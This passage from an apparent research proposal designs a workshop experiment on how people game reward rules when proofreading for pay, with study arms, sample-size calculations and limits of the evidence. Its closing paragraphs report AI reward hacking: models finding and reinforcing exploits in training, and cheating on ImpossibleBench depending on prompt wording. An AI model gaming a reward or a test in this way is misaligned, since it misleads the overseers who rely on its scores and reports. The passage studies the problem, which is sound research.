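- **The judge** holds the list of errors and calculates the true score, which is the number of errors removed minus any new ones introduced. The judge doesn't know which rule the agent worked under.

In the first round, every agent earns 10 cents per reported correction. The rule-writer then drafts a changed rule with the same number of criteria and a detailed rule with more criteria. Each rule-writer has four agents, and a random draw assigns one agent to each arm for the remaining rounds.

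| Arm | Example of the rule from round two | What the agent knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 10 cents per reported correction | The whole rule |
| Changed | A payment for each paragraph reported as free of errors | The whole rule |
| More detailed | Separate rates for reported corrections to spelling, grammar and facts | The whole rule |
| More detailed and secret | The same as the detailed rule | Only that pay depends on several measures of how well they correct the text |

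The arm with the changed rule tests whether any revision would have had the same effect as added detail. The last two arms differ only in disclosure. Honest work should earn about the same in every arm, because otherwise the effect of higher pay could be mistaken for an effect of detail.

In each round, the researchers record the proxy score, the true score and the kind of exploit, such as claiming corrections that the agent never made or splitting one correction into several. These records would show any displacement.

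### How many people it would take

The main outcome is whether an agent's first report after the revision is false. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the Pittsburgh experiment (42 against 22 per cent), with the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, each arm needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.22 × 0.78) / (0.42 − 0.22)² ≈ 82

| What the study should detect | Agents per arm | Agents in all four arms |
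| --- | --- | --- |
| 42% against 22% | 82 | 328 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold to allow for three comparisons | 109 | 436 |
| 32% against 22% | 306 | 1,224 |

The smallest version also needs 82 rule-writers, though one judge can mark many texts. It needs many rule-writers because a study of one detailed rule might show only that this particular rule was bad.

The Pittsburgh difference came from disclosing an unchanged rule. Adding detail to a rule could easily have a smaller effect, so planning for the last row would be safer. Five reports from one person provide less information than five from different people, because someone who misreports once is likely to do so again. If reports from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, collecting five from each reduces the number of agents needed per arm from 82 to about 49. It would fall to 17 if the reports were independent.

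### What a workshop can and can't show

A single successful exploit proves that a rule can be gamed, and the rounds show how quickly people find it. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the rule can't be gamed. If none of 82 people exploits a rule, up to about 3.6 per cent of similar people might still do so. Employees also have months to experiment, colleagues to learn from and more money at stake, so the rate in a workshop can't be used as an estimate of the rate at work.

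It is even weaker evidence of what training would find. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an exploit. If 82 people try once each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 8 per cent. A model that makes 10,000 attempts in training will almost certainly find it, and training will then reinforce it.

Participants may also do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The classroom exercise asks people to think like reward maximisers, so someone who games a rule there may only be following instructions. The main experiment should therefore describe the task neutrally and ask people afterwards what they thought it was about. A separate group could be told explicitly to look for exploits. Comparing the two groups would help distinguish the exploits people can find from those they choose to use.

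Researchers could rehearse the study with language models in place of participants, and the models may find loopholes to fix, as they do in automated rubric repair. But models have no use for the payment, and their training data probably includes discussions of Goodhart's law. *ImpossibleBench* showed that their cheating can also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded, so an estimate based on models could reflect the prompt more than the reward rule. Before using models to estimate how often people misreport, researchers would need to test models and people in the same four arms and check that the differences between arms match.
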